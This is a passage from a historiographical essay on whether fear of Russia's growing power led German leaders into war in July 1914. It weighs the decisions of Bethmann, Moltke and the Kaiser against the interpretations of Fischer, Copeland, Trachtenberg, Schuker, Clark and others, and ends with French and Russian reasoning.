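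Bethmann did not send the proposal to Vienna until that evening, after Austria-Hungary had declared war, and he left out the Kaiser's view that the reason for war had gone. He told Tschirschky to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria-Hungary back. The aim was to let Austria-Hungary achieve its purpose without a world war or, if a world war could not be avoided, to improve the conditions under which Germany would fight it. These instructions are some of the best evidence that Bethmann was taking a calculated risk, because they show that he hoped to avoid the larger war but would not give up the local one to do so.

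### The warnings to Vienna, and Moltke's message

Bethmann changed his tone at about three in the morning on 30 July, when he told Vienna that Germany must decline to be dragged "wantonly and without regard to our advice" into a world war. Gordon Martel, writing for Oxford University Press (2014), describes how Tschirschky put this to a "pale and silent" Berchtold at breakfast and said that refusing all mediation was out of the question. Berchtold then told the Russians that there had been a misunderstanding and that he was willing to talk, but that he would not yield on any point of the ultimatum. Meanwhile, Austria-Hungary's ambassador in St Petersburg was assuring Vienna that Russia was bluffing.

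Trachtenberg thinks that Bethmann gave up on localization because he learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered partial mobilization. If so, his reaction suggests that he had honestly expected Russia to stay out. But Grey had also warned Lichnowsky that day that Britain would probably join a continental war, and the order of events suggests that this warning mattered more. Late on 29 July, when he already knew about the Russian order, Bethmann asked the British ambassador for a promise of neutrality and offered in return to take no territory from France in Europe. He read Grey's warning only afterwards, and then sent the sharp telegrams to Vienna. He threatened his ally only when he faced the prospect of fighting Britain as well as Russia and France.

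A government that wanted continental war on any terms would not have sent those telegrams, because Austria-Hungary might have obeyed. Copeland leaves British intervention out of his ranking for simplicity, so the ranking doesn't cover this moment. His view could still be right in a weaker form, in which Bethmann wanted a continental war only if Britain stayed out.

At nine that evening Bethmann sent another telegram urging Vienna to accept mediation, but he suspended the telegram before midnight, after hearing from the General Staff about military preparations in the east. Berlin did not yet know that Russia had ordered general mobilization. If he had simply lost control of a local war, one would expect him to have pursued mediation for longer, since it was the last chance to contain the war.

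Moltke was giving the opposite advice. According to Austria-Forum, an Austrian online library, Berchtold and Conrad already wanted Austria-Hungary and Germany to answer Russia's partial mobilization with full mobilization. On 30 July Moltke urged Conrad to mobilize against Russia at once, promised that Germany would follow, and advised him to reject further British attempts at mediation. When Berchtold heard this the next morning, he asked whether Moltke or Bethmann ruled in Berlin.

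Moltke wanted war by then, but he had also just received alarming reports about Russia. Its government had begun secret preparations after meetings on 24 and 25 July, and the historian Ulrich Trumpener has shown that German intelligence knew a good deal about them. In a memorandum of 28 July, Moltke had warned Bethmann that Germany's position was getting worse every day. His message to Conrad could have come from the wish for war he had expressed in May or from fear of falling behind in a war he now thought certain, and it probably came from both. His advice may not have made much difference in Vienna, where Berchtold had already refused to give way, but it freed Austria-Hungary from having to take Bethmann's warnings seriously.

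### Bethmann's statement of 30 July

On the same day, according to Fischer's *War of Illusions*, Bethmann told the Prussian cabinet that Russian mobilization measures "could not be compared" with those of western Europe. He added that Russia did not want war but that Austria-Hungary had forced it to act. Fischer used this to excuse Russia's general mobilization. If Bethmann himself did not think the mobilization meant war, Germany could have kept negotiating, and it freely chose to declare war, with the mobilization as a pretext.

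Volker Berghahn repeated the quotation, and Ferguson relied on Berghahn to argue that Moltke and Bethmann privately accepted the Russian view of mobilization.

Trachtenberg checked the minutes and found that Bethmann had been misread in two ways. Bethmann was talking about the partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. He could not have meant the general mobilization, because Berlin did not learn of it until the next morning. He was also summarizing Russia's case rather than giving his own opinion. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, had said the same things to the German ambassador on 29 July, and Bethmann followed the ambassador's report almost word for word. He then disputed Sazonov's case, saying that the four Austro-Hungarian corps in the south were not aimed at Russia and that the corps in Bohemia were there largely because Vienna doubted the loyalty of the Czechs.

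Trachtenberg is clearly right about the text. Fischer's own book quotes Bethmann saying a week earlier that after a Russian mobilization "we have to strike immediately" to have any chance of winning, which is evidence against Fischer's reading. Stephen Schuker still maintains that Bethmann must have known Russia could cancel its mobilization, because its army was so widely dispersed and Sazonov was inclined to peace. That may be true, but it is an inference that the statement of 30 July does not support.

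The correction removes one piece of evidence that Germany seized on Russia's mobilization as an excuse, but it does not show that Bethmann regretted having the excuse.

### Waiting for Russia to mobilize

Bethmann wanted Russia to order general mobilization before Germany did, because the Social Democrats would then support the war as a defence against the tsar, and Britain might hesitate to join in. Copeland and Fischer both see this as stage management for a war that Berlin had already chosen. Bethmann was certainly managing appearances, but he would have had the same reason to wait if he still hoped that Russia would hold back, or if he thought the danger was mostly bluff. A Bavarian diplomat reported that even on 30 July Bethmann was unsure whether the Russian and French measures were a "simple bluff".

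News of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin on the morning of 31 July, and that afternoon Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop. Given the Schlieffen Plan, almost any German government would have done something similar, so the ultimatum is better evidence about the plan than about the motive.

Germany gained nothing militarily by declaring war on Russia on 1 August, because it did not intend to fight Russia in earnest for weeks. Bethmann had not told the Russians that a declaration would follow, and Copeland says that Moltke was the only senior soldier who knew of the plan. Copeland concludes that Berlin wanted to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching a last-minute settlement. He also cites the memoirs of George Buchanan, the British ambassador in St Petersburg. According to Buchanan, a German official had told a neutral diplomat that the German government's only fear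 was that Russia would back down.

Buchanan's story is third-hand and dates from 1923. The idea that Berlin feared a settlement is also doubtful, since Berchtold had made no real concessions and Austria-Hungary had ordered general mobilization on 31 July. Bethmann said international law required a declaration of war before an attack. Copeland calls this absurd from a government about to invade neutral Belgium. It is a poor excuse, but a clumsy government short of time might have believed it. The declaration does show that by 1 August nobody in charge was trying to gain even a few more days.

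### The Kaiser's order of 1 August

Just after the Kaiser signed the German mobilization order on 1 August, a report arrived from London that Britain would keep France neutral. He was overjoyed and told Moltke to halt the deployment in the west so that Germany could send the army against Russia alone.

Moltke replied that this was impossible because the whole army "would fall into disarray", patrols were already in Luxembourg, and the division from Trier was following them. According to Admiral Müller's diary, Moltke added that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. Schuker notes that Moltke had to obey when the Kaiser insisted on holding up the advance, which went ahead only once the report turned out to be mistaken.

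Copeland reads the remark about Russia as proof that Moltke feared peace. The wording supports that reading, but Moltke was also arguing about whether to stop millions of men and thousands of trains. Another reversal would have left Germany in confusion next to a Russia that could resume mobilizing at any time. Moltke had reason to dread that even if he had not wanted war a week before.

The Kaiser's reaction shows that he had no wish to fight France for its own sake. This counts against the version of the Fischer thesis in which Germany sought dominance over the whole continent. It is consistent with a preventive motive, because he was not trying to avoid war with Russia, and a war against an isolated Russia would have been the best preventive war Germany could get.

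Moltke's objection is more surprising because he had long feared Russia. Germany appeared to have a chance to fight Russia alone, but he couldn't take it without the eastern plan he had dropped in 1913.

### Delight and dread in Berlin

Fischer and Röhl use diaries to argue that German leaders were pleased when war came. Müller wrote that the mood was brilliant and that the government had done very well in making Germany look like the victim of an attack. General Karl von Wenninger, Bavaria's military attaché, saw "beaming faces everywhere" and officers shaking hands in the corridors at the War Ministry on 31 July.

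Trachtenberg objects that they leave out evidence about the men who made the decisions. Bethmann told the Prussian cabinet on 30 July that every government wanted peace but that "control had been lost". The Kaiser wrote that day that a net had suddenly been thrown over Germany's head, and blamed the British. In his memorandum of 28 July, Moltke predicted a war that would destroy the civilization of almost all Europe for decades. On the night of 30–31 July he told his adjutant, Hans von Haeften, that Britain would join the war and that nobody knew how it would end. Haeften published the remark in 1917. In his private papers he added that Moltke had broken down in tears.

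Schuker thinks the diaries deserve more trust than Bethmann's words to the cabinet, which he suspects Bethmann framed so that they would reach the Social Democrats. That doubt is reasonable, but it does not apply to the Kaiser's scribbled note or to Haeften's private account. Wenninger was describing officers in a corridor who had made none of the decisions. Müller was praising the government's skill at fixing the blame, which he could have done even if he thought the war a misfortune.

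German leaders probably did dread war, but that doesn't show why they acted as they did. Copeland accepts that they expected a catastrophe and argues that they chose it as the lesser evil. Moltke is the clearest example, since he repeatedly asked for war and wept when it came.

### A war without preparation

Germany had made very little economic preparation for a long war. The historians Lothar Burchardt and Stig Förster have established this in detail, and Trachtenberg cites it against Fischer's claim that Germany began to prepare seriously at the end of 1912. Military cooperation with Austria-Hungary was also poor. Moltke asked Conrad only at the last minute to turn his main strength against Russia instead of dividing it between Russia and Serbia, and the Austrians refused.

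Moltke had predicted as early as 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting, and some General Staff studies found that the plan to surround the French army could not work. Förster says that reasonable men who believed this could either prepare for a long war or avoid one. Germany went to war without stockpiling the food and raw materials that only a long war would require.

This lack of preparation is strong evidence against the idea that Berlin planned the war years ahead. It is weaker evidence about a decision taken in July 1914, because no government can build a war economy in four weeks, and buying grain abroad would have alerted everyone. Schuker also says that Germany had nearly finished its advance preparations for mobilization by 18 July, so the army could be ready to march even though the country was not ready for a long war. Ferguson treats the lack of preparation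 as part of the cause, since leaders who could not keep up in the arms race had a reason to risk war early.

The Kaiser's behaviour from 28 July best fits a belief that the war could be confined to Austria-Hungary and Serbia, while Moltke was working for war by 30 July. Bethmann made more of the decisions than either of them, and most of his decisions fit a calculated risk. The table therefore gives a separate verdict for each act.

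| Act | Sought a continental war | Took a calculated risk | Expected localization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise of support, 5–6 July, with Russia thought unready | Possible | Fits well | Fits well |
| Pressure on Vienna to act fast | Possible | Fits well | Fits well |
| Undermining British mediation, 26–27 July | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The Kaiser's "Halt in Belgrade", 28 July | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits well |
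| Bethmann's late and weakened version of it | Fits | Fits well | Fits poorly |
| Bethmann's warnings to Vienna, early on 30 July | Fits only if Berlin insisted on British neutrality | Fits well | Fits |
| Bethmann's suspended telegram, late on 30 July | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Moltke's message to Conrad, 30 July | Fits well | Possible | Hard to explain |
| Waiting for Russia to mobilize first | Fits | Fits | Fits |
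| Early declaration of war on Russia, 1 August | Fits well | Fits | Fits poorly |
| The Kaiser's attempt to fight Russia alone, 1 August | Fits only if Russia was the sole target | Fits well | Possible |
| Lack of economic preparation | Hard to explain if Berlin planned the war years ahead | Fits | Fits well |

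## How historians disagree about the preventive motive

Bethmann's decisions in July 1914 fit a calculated risk better than a plan for continental war, but they don't explain why he thought the risk worth taking. Historians have argued about this for a century, partly over definitions. Two historians can agree that German leaders feared Russia's growth and still disagree about whether the fear was reasonable, whether it makes 1914 a preventive war, and whether it clears Germany of blame.

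### A war for dominance

Fritz Fischer argued in *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (roughly "grasping for world power", 1961), and then in *War of Illusions*, that German leaders had wanted a much larger place in the world since the 1890s. In his view, they saw their chance shrinking as Russia and France armed, and they used the murder in Sarajevo to go to war while they could still win. Fischer thus attributed the war's timing to fear of Russia and its purpose to a desire for dominance. The American historian Gerald Feldman, reviewing the second book in 1971, wrote that Fischer was trying to convict Germany of an aggressive preventive war rather than a defensive one.

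Fischer's best evidence is what Germany did after the war began. Within weeks, Bethmann's office was drafting plans for annexations and German economic control of central Europe, and Fischer thought aims so large must have existed before August. But governments often enlarge their aims once they are fighting. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Marc Trachtenberg compares Fischer's reasoning to citing a man's smoking and bad heart to explain his death in a plane crash. Fischer showed that German leaders had wanted world power, but he found no document connecting that wish to the promise of 5–6 July. Before the war, Germany had also begun to put the army ahead of the fleet, which makes more sense for a country worried about Russia than for one trying to replace Britain overseas.

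Fischer's followers defended the thesis for decades. Imanuel Geiss, who had gathered documents for him, wrote in 1972 that nobody could still deny Germany's predominant part in the outbreak of war. John Röhl draws on diaries and letters to argue more broadly that the court, the generals, the diplomats and much of the press had come to accept war over a long period, so his case does not depend on a single meeting in December 1912. This is good evidence that many influential Germans were willing to fight, but weaker evidence of a decision to start a war, because Röhl's sources also show the Kaiser and his advisers expecting Russia to stay out.

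Fischer also gave a domestic reason for the war. He argued that landowners, industrialists and officers felt threatened by the rise of the Social Democrats and hoped that success abroad would keep them in power. Hans-Ulrich Wehler and other German historians built this into a general theory of the German Empire, which was close to orthodox for a time in the 1970s. Most historians dropped it because they could not find the motive in the records of the people who made the decisions. Bethmann expected a war to strengthen the Social Democrats, and the French historian Raymond Poidevin, who worked through the German archives on business and finance, found no document in which business leaders called for war. This criticism does not apply to Niall Ferguson's point about taxes, a different domestic explanation, because he argues only that German politics kept the army too small, which made the fear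 of Russia worse.

The argument over Fischer was bitter because it was also about the Nazis. Gerhard Ritter, a conservative historian who had fought in the First World War, replied in 1962 that Bethmann had acted defensively, to save Germany's only reliable ally, and that the military timetable then forced him into a wider war. According to 1914-1918-online, Ritter wanted to separate Hitler from older German traditions, while Fischer, who had once been open to Nazi ideas himself, thought the same authoritarian tradition ran through both wars. In 1964 the West German government withdrew its support for Fischer's lecture tour of the United States. Both sides therefore argued more about guilt than about what Bethmann had feared.

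By the 1980s, historians had reached a rough consensus. Mombauer writes in *Guilt or Responsibility?* (2015) that few fully accepted Fischer's argument that the war was premeditated, but most agreed that Germany bore more responsibility than the other great powers.

### Calculated risk

Some of Fischer's critics accepted that Bethmann had knowingly risked a European war but explained his reasons differently. In the 1960s Andreas Hillgruber drew on a book Kurt Riezler had published shortly before the crisis. Riezler thought a government could exploit the great powers' fear of war and win concessions by seeming readier than its rivals to let a crisis escalate. Hillgruber argued that Bethmann tried this in July. Karl Dietrich Erdmann, quoting Riezler's diary in 1964, presented a gloomier chancellor, who felt that a fate stronger than any human power was hanging over Europe. Konrad Jarausch combined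 the two interpretations. He argued that Bethmann wanted a local success that would save Austria-Hungary and perhaps split the Entente, and accepted the danger of a larger war because he thought Germany's position was getting worse anyway.

A sense of decline can produce this behaviour even in someone who dreads war. The leader in the earlier example values a local war at 1, doing nothing at 0 and a continental war at −9, so he should accept at most a one-in-ten chance of the war spreading. If he expects Russia to dominate Germany within a few years, he might value doing nothing at −3 instead, and he should then accept up to a four-in-ten chance, even though he dislikes war as much as before. Bethmann's forebodings about revolution and ruin, which Trachtenberg cites against Fischer, therefore do not count against a preventive motive.

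The school's weakness is that it relies on the disputed July entries of the Riezler diary. The historian Stephen Schuker raises a different objection. He sees little difference between a government that sets out to start a war and one that adopts a policy it knows will probably lead to war. He may be right about blame, but the difference matters a great deal for explaining the decision, because a government that was only risking war would have been relieved if Russia had backed down, while one that wanted war would have been disappointed.

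Gerd Krumeich, a German historian of the war, accepts that Germany was gambling and still blames it most. As Mombauer reports his view, Berlin used the Serbian quarrel to test whether Russia was ready and willing to fight, and acted from "a distinctive fear of the future" rather than from hopes of world power. If the Germans meant it as a test of Russian hostility, it was a bad one, because a Russia with no intention of attacking Germany might still have fought to protect Serbia. Berlin would then have learned nothing about what Russia intended to do in 1917.

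### Soldiers who doubted their own plan

Fischer assumed that the generals were confident, writing that they regarded the Schlieffen Plan as an infallible recipe for victory. His thesis depends on some such confidence, because a state rarely tries to conquer a continent with an army it expects to fail. The work of Lothar Burchardt and Stig Förster on the younger Moltke's doubts therefore weakened the thesis more than most arguments about documents did. Burchardt found that Moltke and some other senior officers were thinking of a war of perhaps two years. If a general expects a long and ruinous war and still asks for it soon, the belief that the same war will otherwise come later on worse terms explains his choice much better than ambition does.

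Förster calls Moltke's position crazy and thinks that anyone who understood modern war should have relied on deterrence alone. Trachtenberg replies that an army deters nobody if its rivals know that its government will never use it, so no great power before 1914 would have ruled out war. He is right, but a government can be willing to fight if attacked and still choose not to risk a war in a particular summer.

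Mombauer, who has written a study of Moltke, calls the historian Sean McMeekin's claim that the Germans went to war expecting to lose unsubstantiated. She quotes Hugo von Lerchenfeld, the Bavarian envoy, who wrote on 3 August that everyone seemed to be turning against Germany but that he shared the soldiers' confidence. She also quotes Wilhelm Groener of the General Staff, who recalled that the Schlieffen Plan had let its officers await war calmly. Groener is the weaker witness because he was writing after the war, but Lerchenfeld wrote on the day Germany declared war on France, when officers had good reason to sound confident. Mombauer suggests that German leaders may have felt superior for the moment but afraid of what was coming. That state of mind makes "better now than later" persuasive even to people who don't expect an easy victory.

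Schuker and Trachtenberg, who agree on little else about Germany, both hold that the civilians made the final decision. Moltke's preventive motive can therefore explain the war only to the extent that Bethmann and the Kaiser believed his forecast.

### Shared responsibility

In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark asked how the war came about rather than why. He described governments that poorly understood one another's intentions, had little mutual trust and reacted quickly to each other. In his view the Germans were not the only imperialists in Europe, nor the only people "to succumb to paranoia". On this account German fear of Russia was real, but it reflected a habit of mind shared by leaders in several capitals.

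Clark's great strength is taking the other governments seriously. He shows that Austria-Hungary had good reason to regard Serbia as dangerous, and that Russian and French decisions mattered as much to Berlin as German decisions did to St Petersburg and Paris. Readers of Fischer could easily forget that Bethmann was reacting to other governments. Clark's book also suited public opinion in Germany, where it had sold about 200,000 copies by April 2014. In a poll that January, only 19 per cent of Germans said their country bore the main responsibility for the war.

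Mombauer criticizes Clark for omitting much of the evidence of German scheming before the war, and thinks Germany would have looked worse in his book if he had given it the same attention as Serbia, Russia and France. Gordon Martel objects to the title, *The Sleepwalkers*, insisting that the men of 1914 made rational and carefully calculated choices. His objection matters for the preventive motive because a leader who compares his chances in 1914 with his chances in 1917 is making a calculation, even if his estimates are wrong. Clark can explain why leaders distrusted one another, but that does not settle whether German leaders made this comparison and acted on it.

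### The case that prevention played no part

Two respected historians deny that Germany's leaders acted from a preventive motive. Hew Strachan writes that Bethmann was not thinking in terms of preventive war, and that Moltke's thinking about it "played no role in July 1914". Thomas Otte also writes that Bethmann gave no thought to a preventive war, and that he was trying to keep the conflict local.

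Some of the record supports the historians who play down the preventive motive. Moltke was away taking a cure when Germany gave Austria-Hungary the blank cheque. Bethmann had told Lerchenfeld a month earlier that the Kaiser would never wage a preventive war, and for most of July the government pursued localization. Civilian leaders had heard the military's arguments for preventive war for years without acting on them.

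Bethmann's own words count against this view, above all his admission to Friedrich Thimme that the soldiers' forecast had affected how the government handled Serbia. Trachtenberg, who is not trying to defend Fischer, thinks it irrefutable that preventive thinking influenced German policy. Strachan's claim about Moltke is particularly hard to sustain, because Moltke's forecast could matter without his being in Berlin on 5 July. He had apparently given it to Gottlieb von Jagow that spring, and Jagow repeated much of it to Prince Lichnowsky.

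Otte's position is closer to the others than it sounds. He concludes that every great power except Britain acted from a sense of weakness, which made it hard for them to pull back. A sense of weakness that pushes a government to take risks is most of what the calculated-risk school means by a preventive motive. Otte rejects the idea that Bethmann chose a European war for that reason, as does Jarausch.

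### Trachtenberg and Copeland on what Germany wanted

The contributors to the 2017 forum by Jervis and colleagues mostly accept that Germany feared Russian power, but they disagree about what follows from that. Trachtenberg grants that the preventive motive was important in Berlin. He denies that this makes Germany chiefly responsible for the war, partly because he finds similar reasoning in France, and partly because people excuse the same reasoning when they approve of the cause.

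Trachtenberg takes his examples from American history. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers expected Germany to beat the Soviet Union and then to need about two years to organize what it had conquered. They thought the United States should fight before that time was up, and Roosevelt told Winston Churchill that he would become more and more provocative in the Atlantic. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy accepted a risk of nuclear war that two scholars later put at one in three. Trachtenberg believes that Kennedy wanted the confrontation while America was still ahead in strategic weapons. He asks whether historians would now condemn Kennedy for the choice they praise if the Soviets had refused to give way.

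This is a good argument against any rule that whoever knowingly risks war is guilty. It helps Germany's case less than Trachtenberg suggests, because the threats were so different. By 1941 Hitler had overrun most of Europe, and in 1962 Soviet missiles were already in Cuba, while Russia in 1914 had not yet finished recruiting the soldiers who worried Moltke. Trachtenberg accepts that the cases differ and says that historians should judge a policy as a whole, by whether it made sense given the balance of power. He admits that Germany does badly on that test too. It could have stayed on the defensive in the west, which would probably have kept Britain out. It could also have agreed to talks and made demands that London found reasonable, which might have split the Entente. He thinks the other powers' policies were open to similar criticism.

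Dale Copeland believes Germany wanted the continental war. He defines preventive war more strictly than Trachtenberg does. His preventive leader believes that peace could continue but rejects it because it would let a rival overtake him. This excludes a government that thinks war is inevitable and prefers to fight with its allies beside it. In the numerical example, Jarausch's Bethmann thinks doing nothing is bad but better than a continental war, which he values at −9. Copeland's Bethmann would value doing nothing at −10 or lower, and would back Austria-Hungary even if he knew the war would spread.

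Copeland thinks Germany's decline was steep enough to justify such a ranking in its leaders' eyes. Russia had about three times Germany's population and forty times its land, and French money was speeding its growth, so German leaders could see no peaceful way to stop it. He also cites the Riezler diary, in which Bethmann said on 8 July that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have a prospect of splitting the Entente. Copeland takes the word "still" to mean that peace was the second choice.

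The word "still" is weak evidence for a ranking, since people also use it to console themselves about a risk. Copeland's theory does explain why a local war might not have been enough, because defeating Serbia would have left Russia's army and railways untouched. But Bethmann hoped that a local success would separate Russia from France, and the General Staff's forecast for 1917 concerned a war against both. Splitting them would have removed much of the danger without a continental war. Copeland must also explain why Bethmann threatened Austria-Hungary on 30 July if a settlement was the outcome he feared.

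Read strictly, Copeland's definition excludes a case that most people would take as a model of preventive thinking. In December 1912 Moltke called war unavoidable and wanted it soon, but the definition does not cover him because he thought war was coming anyway. Copeland could answer that only decisions of the kind Moltke was urging made war unavoidable in 1912, whereas a government that expects an attack within days really has lost the option of peace. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on whether a leader's belief that war is inevitable was justified, and not only on whether he held it.

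### Whether Russia would have attacked

Schuker thinks the German belief was not justified at all. In his view, no one can reasonably call a war "preventive" by pointing to a vague threat at some indefinite future date. He argues that German leaders assumed without evidence that a rearmed Russia would attack them, because they had absorbed a popular Darwinism in which Slavs and Teutons were bound to fight.

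He has a good deal of evidence about what Russia wanted. Russia was trading more with Germany, had accepted the German-backed railway from Berlin to Baghdad, and had agreed to connect its Caucasus lines to it. Almost three-quarters of Russia's foreign trade, including nearly all its exported grain, passed through the Turkish Straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, so its main ambitions lay to the south. Russia gave way when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, and again when the powers drew Albania's borders at the end of 1912. None of this suggests that Russia was waiting until 1917 to invade East Prussia.

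But Russia could have become dangerous to Germany without planning to attack it. In 1913 Germany sent General Otto Liman von Sanders to help rebuild the Ottoman army, which alarmed the Russian government because the Ottomans controlled the Straits. In the Balkans, Clark finds that Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, regarded Serbia as the rightful heir to Austria-Hungary's South Slav lands and thought the empire would not last much longer. Sazonov also told his colleagues on 24 July that another retreat would invite further challenges. The Russian army was not yet ready then, and he would hardly have been more willing to back down once the Great Programme was complete. McMeekin argues that Russia went to war in 1914 to seize Constantinople and the Straits, though according to Mombauer he has not convinced most of his colleagues.

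There is therefore little evidence that Russia would later have attacked Germany, and fairly strong evidence that it would have put pressure on Austria-Hungary. Expecting either could give Germany a preventive motive, but German leaders would have had better evidence for their case if they had said that by 1917 they might have to choose between abandoning their ally and fighting at a disadvantage. Jagow says something close to this at the start of his letter to Lichnowsky.

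Robert Jervis does not find German fears of a rearmed Russia unreasonable, but he adds that better policies might have dealt with the problem. Many in his field would argue that a prudent government has to look at what its neighbours could do, because intentions can change with a new minister while armies take years to build. Jagow made the same point when he called the Russian government of the time peaceful but worried about its successors.

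Jervis is persuasive that Germany had reason to worry, and Schuker that war was the wrong remedy. No German minister could have been sure what Russian policy would be in 1917. But the same uncertainty exists about every growing neighbour, and if it were enough to justify war, Britain should have fought the United States in the 1890s. Germany might also have done well without a war. Russia might have expanded in another direction or fallen into revolution, and Germany, with the second-largest economy in the world, might have come to lead Europe through trade. The shipping magnate Albert Ballin and the banker Max Warburg both tried to persuade the Kaiser to wait.

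Schuker's conclusion that the war was not preventive is harder to accept, because he also writes that Bethmann, Moltke and Jagow took it "as an article of faith" that Russia would strike once it could. If they believed that and acted on it, they had a preventive motive, however foolish the belief was. Schuker cites Michael Walzer's work of moral philosophy, *Just and Unjust Wars*, for his definition, and he treats "preventive" as a partial excuse that Germany did not deserve. Levy uses the word for a motive, which leaders can have whether or not the threat is real.

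### Facts, definitions and blame

| Historian | Did fear of Russia's growth affect German policy? | What did Berlin want in July? | Was it a preventive war? | Who was chiefly responsible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fischer | Yes, it set the date | A continental war | Yes, for aggressive ends | Germany |
| Copeland | Yes, decisively | A continental war | Yes | Germany alone |
| Trachtenberg | Yes | A local war | Largely | No one country |
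| Schuker | Yes, though the fear was baseless | To split the Entente, at the risk of war | No | Germany |
| Otte | A sense of weakness did | A local war | No | Nearly every government |

Schuker and Copeland disagree about whether the war was preventive but agree about who was responsible. Trachtenberg shares Copeland's view of the motive but not of responsibility. So a historian's view of Germany's guilt is a poor guide to what he thinks Bethmann feared.

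What Berlin wanted is a question of fact that new evidence could settle. A reliable note from the first week of July in which Bethmann compared a continental war with leaving things alone would help more than further argument, but his papers are gone and nobody has found such a note elsewhere. Whether to call the war preventive depends on how much of the decision the preventive motive has to explain. Under Levy's test, it must be the primary cause, so if Bethmann mainly wanted to rescue Austria-Hungary, he did not start a preventive war, even if fear of Russia's strength by 1917 made him bolder.

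Neither answer settles whether Germany was to blame. Trachtenberg thinks historians can agree on every fact and still disagree about blame, because their moral standards come from outside the facts. Schuker sees no real difference between explaining the war and judging it. Jervis points out that people can easily blame a country whatever its leaders believed. They blame leaders who were confident of winning for misreading the situation, and pessimistic leaders for going ahead when they knew better. He also suggests looking further back, since a government may respond reasonably to an encirclement it brought on itself. Germany had built a fleet that pushed Britain towards France and Russia, so even a well-founded fear in 1914 would not excuse its earlier policy.

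### Opinion after the centenary

Historians published many books around the war's hundredth anniversary and came to agree on some points. In 2015 Mombauer found that they no longer thought the war inevitable, that they explained it by the choices of individuals rather than by alliances or arms races, and that most preferred to speak of responsibility rather than guilt. They still disagreed about whose choices mattered most. Margaret MacMillan, for instance, put the greatest responsibility on Austria-Hungary's determination to destroy Serbia, Germany's support for it and Russia's haste to mobilize.

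Historians disagree about how widely Fischer's thesis is still accepted. In a 2014 review of six new books, the historian R. J. W. Evans called it "almost dead", while Schuker maintained in 2017 that some version of it still dominated in the English-speaking world. They may have had different claims in mind. Hardly anyone now argues that Germany planned the war from December 1912, but plenty of historians still think that Germany did more to cause it than any other power except perhaps Austria-Hungary.

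The preventive motive has held up better than the rest of the Fischer thesis. Copeland declares Fischer's domestic explanation dead and his preventive one "alive and well", and Trachtenberg, who set out to criticize Fischer, accepts that the motive played a part. Krumeich rejects the idea of a bid for world power, but he also puts fear of the future at the centre of German decisions. Strachan and Otte, who deny the motive, are in a minority. However, Copeland's further claim that fear made Berlin prefer a continental war to peace has much less support than the motive itself.

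## French and Russian thinking, and what bargaining theory explains

Marc Trachtenberg does not hold Germany chiefly responsible for the war, partly because he finds that its enemies reasoned much as German leaders did. If he is right, French and Russian reasoning is puzzling, because France and Russia were gaining on Germany, and a country that is gaining normally has good reason to wait.

### French generals and President Poincaré

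Trachtenberg takes much of his French evidence from the historian Stefan Schmidt's 2009 book on French policy in the July Crisis, which he summarizes in the forum by Jervis and colleagues. Early in 1913 a senior British general reported that French soldiers thought it "far better for France" if a conflict were not postponed too long. General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-highest officer in the French army, favoured an immediate war because France and Russia were ready and Austria-Hungary was in confusion. He had already told the Russian military attaché twice in late 1912 that he would like a war.

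At the end of July 1914 Castelnau wrote to his son that he had told "the highest authorities" that France would never find a strategically better occasion. On 30 July the Russian attaché noticed "unconcealed joy" in the French General Staff. The next day, German officers were shaking hands in the corridors of their War Ministry.

Castelnau had not told his government that he thought the army would be better prepared, in technical terms, if the war came a year later. He still called this the best possible occasion, probably for a reason other than the state of his own army, and most likely because of Russia. France could count on Russian help in a war that began over Serbia, but was much less sure of it in a war that began over Morocco or Alsace-Lorraine.

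Much of the other French military evidence shows confidence, which is different from a preventive motive. In September 1912 the French General Staff concluded that a war over Serbia would leave Germany and Austria-Hungary "at the mercy of the Entente". In May 1914 the Belgian minister in Paris wrote that men who had been afraid of a war with Germany two years earlier now said they were sure to win. Officers who think they can win may simply see an opportunity. The French officers were thinking preventively only if they also expected that opportunity to pass.

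Raymond Poincaré, the French president, is a better case, because he worried openly about losing Russia. In October 1912, while still prime minister, he told the Russian ambassador that he was not afraid of having to "initiate a war under certain circumstances". In July 1914 he heard that Russia would advise the Serbs not to resist an Austro-Hungarian invasion and to leave their fate to the great powers. He called this an "abdication" and a black day for the alliance. The Russians' anxiety about getting Britain on their side also irritated him, and he wondered whether they were looking for a way out.

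Trachtenberg's favourite piece of evidence comes from one of Schmidt's footnotes. After the United States offered to mediate, Poincaré noted on 6 August, a few days into the war, that nothing worse could happen to France than for Germany to accept. In his view, France would not have won, and Germany would be as powerful as ever and would soon threaten France again. Trachtenberg asks whether Poincaré was not thinking, at least to some degree, like Bethmann.

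His calculation was to some degree comparable to Bethmann's, but the date weakens the parallel. Bethmann made his in early July, when Europe was still at peace. By this point Germany had declared war on France three days earlier and was already in Belgium. Many leaders who never wanted a war have refused to stop one halfway, for fear of having to fight it again.

Schmidt seems to have been of two minds about whether France fought a preventive war. His book denies it, but according to a report of a 2011 conference in London, he said there that France had, and Gerd Krumeich agreed with him.

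### Sukhomlinov's boasts and doubts

The most warlike Russian remark on record came from Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister. In November 1912 he pressed for military measures against Austria-Hungary that the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, thought might start a war. When Kokovtsov objected, Sukhomlinov answered that war was unavoidable anyway, that Russia would benefit from beginning it "as soon as possible", and that he and the tsar believed in their army. When the ministers met the next day, Kokovtsov argued that Russia was unprepared, Sukhomlinov said the army was in splendid condition, and most of their colleagues seemed to side with Sukhomlinov.

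The story comes from Kokovtsov's memoirs, published in English in 1935. He had lost his post in early 1914 as the hard-liners gained influence, so he had a strong motive to make his old opponent Sukhomlinov look reckless. The historian Dominic Lieven thinks the account needs careful handling, though he does not accuse Kokovtsov of misreporting what Sukhomlinov said.

Sukhomlinov probably did not believe it himself. During the July Crisis he took a hard line in official meetings but made sure, through informal channels, that the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, knew how weak Russia was. Trachtenberg therefore thinks Christopher Clark was wrong to take his 1912 remark at face value. Trachtenberg considers it more important that a war minister felt he had to talk this way. Patriotic feeling was strong among the landowners, officials and newspaper readers on whom the government depended, and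 a minister who admitted that the army was not ready risked looking weak.

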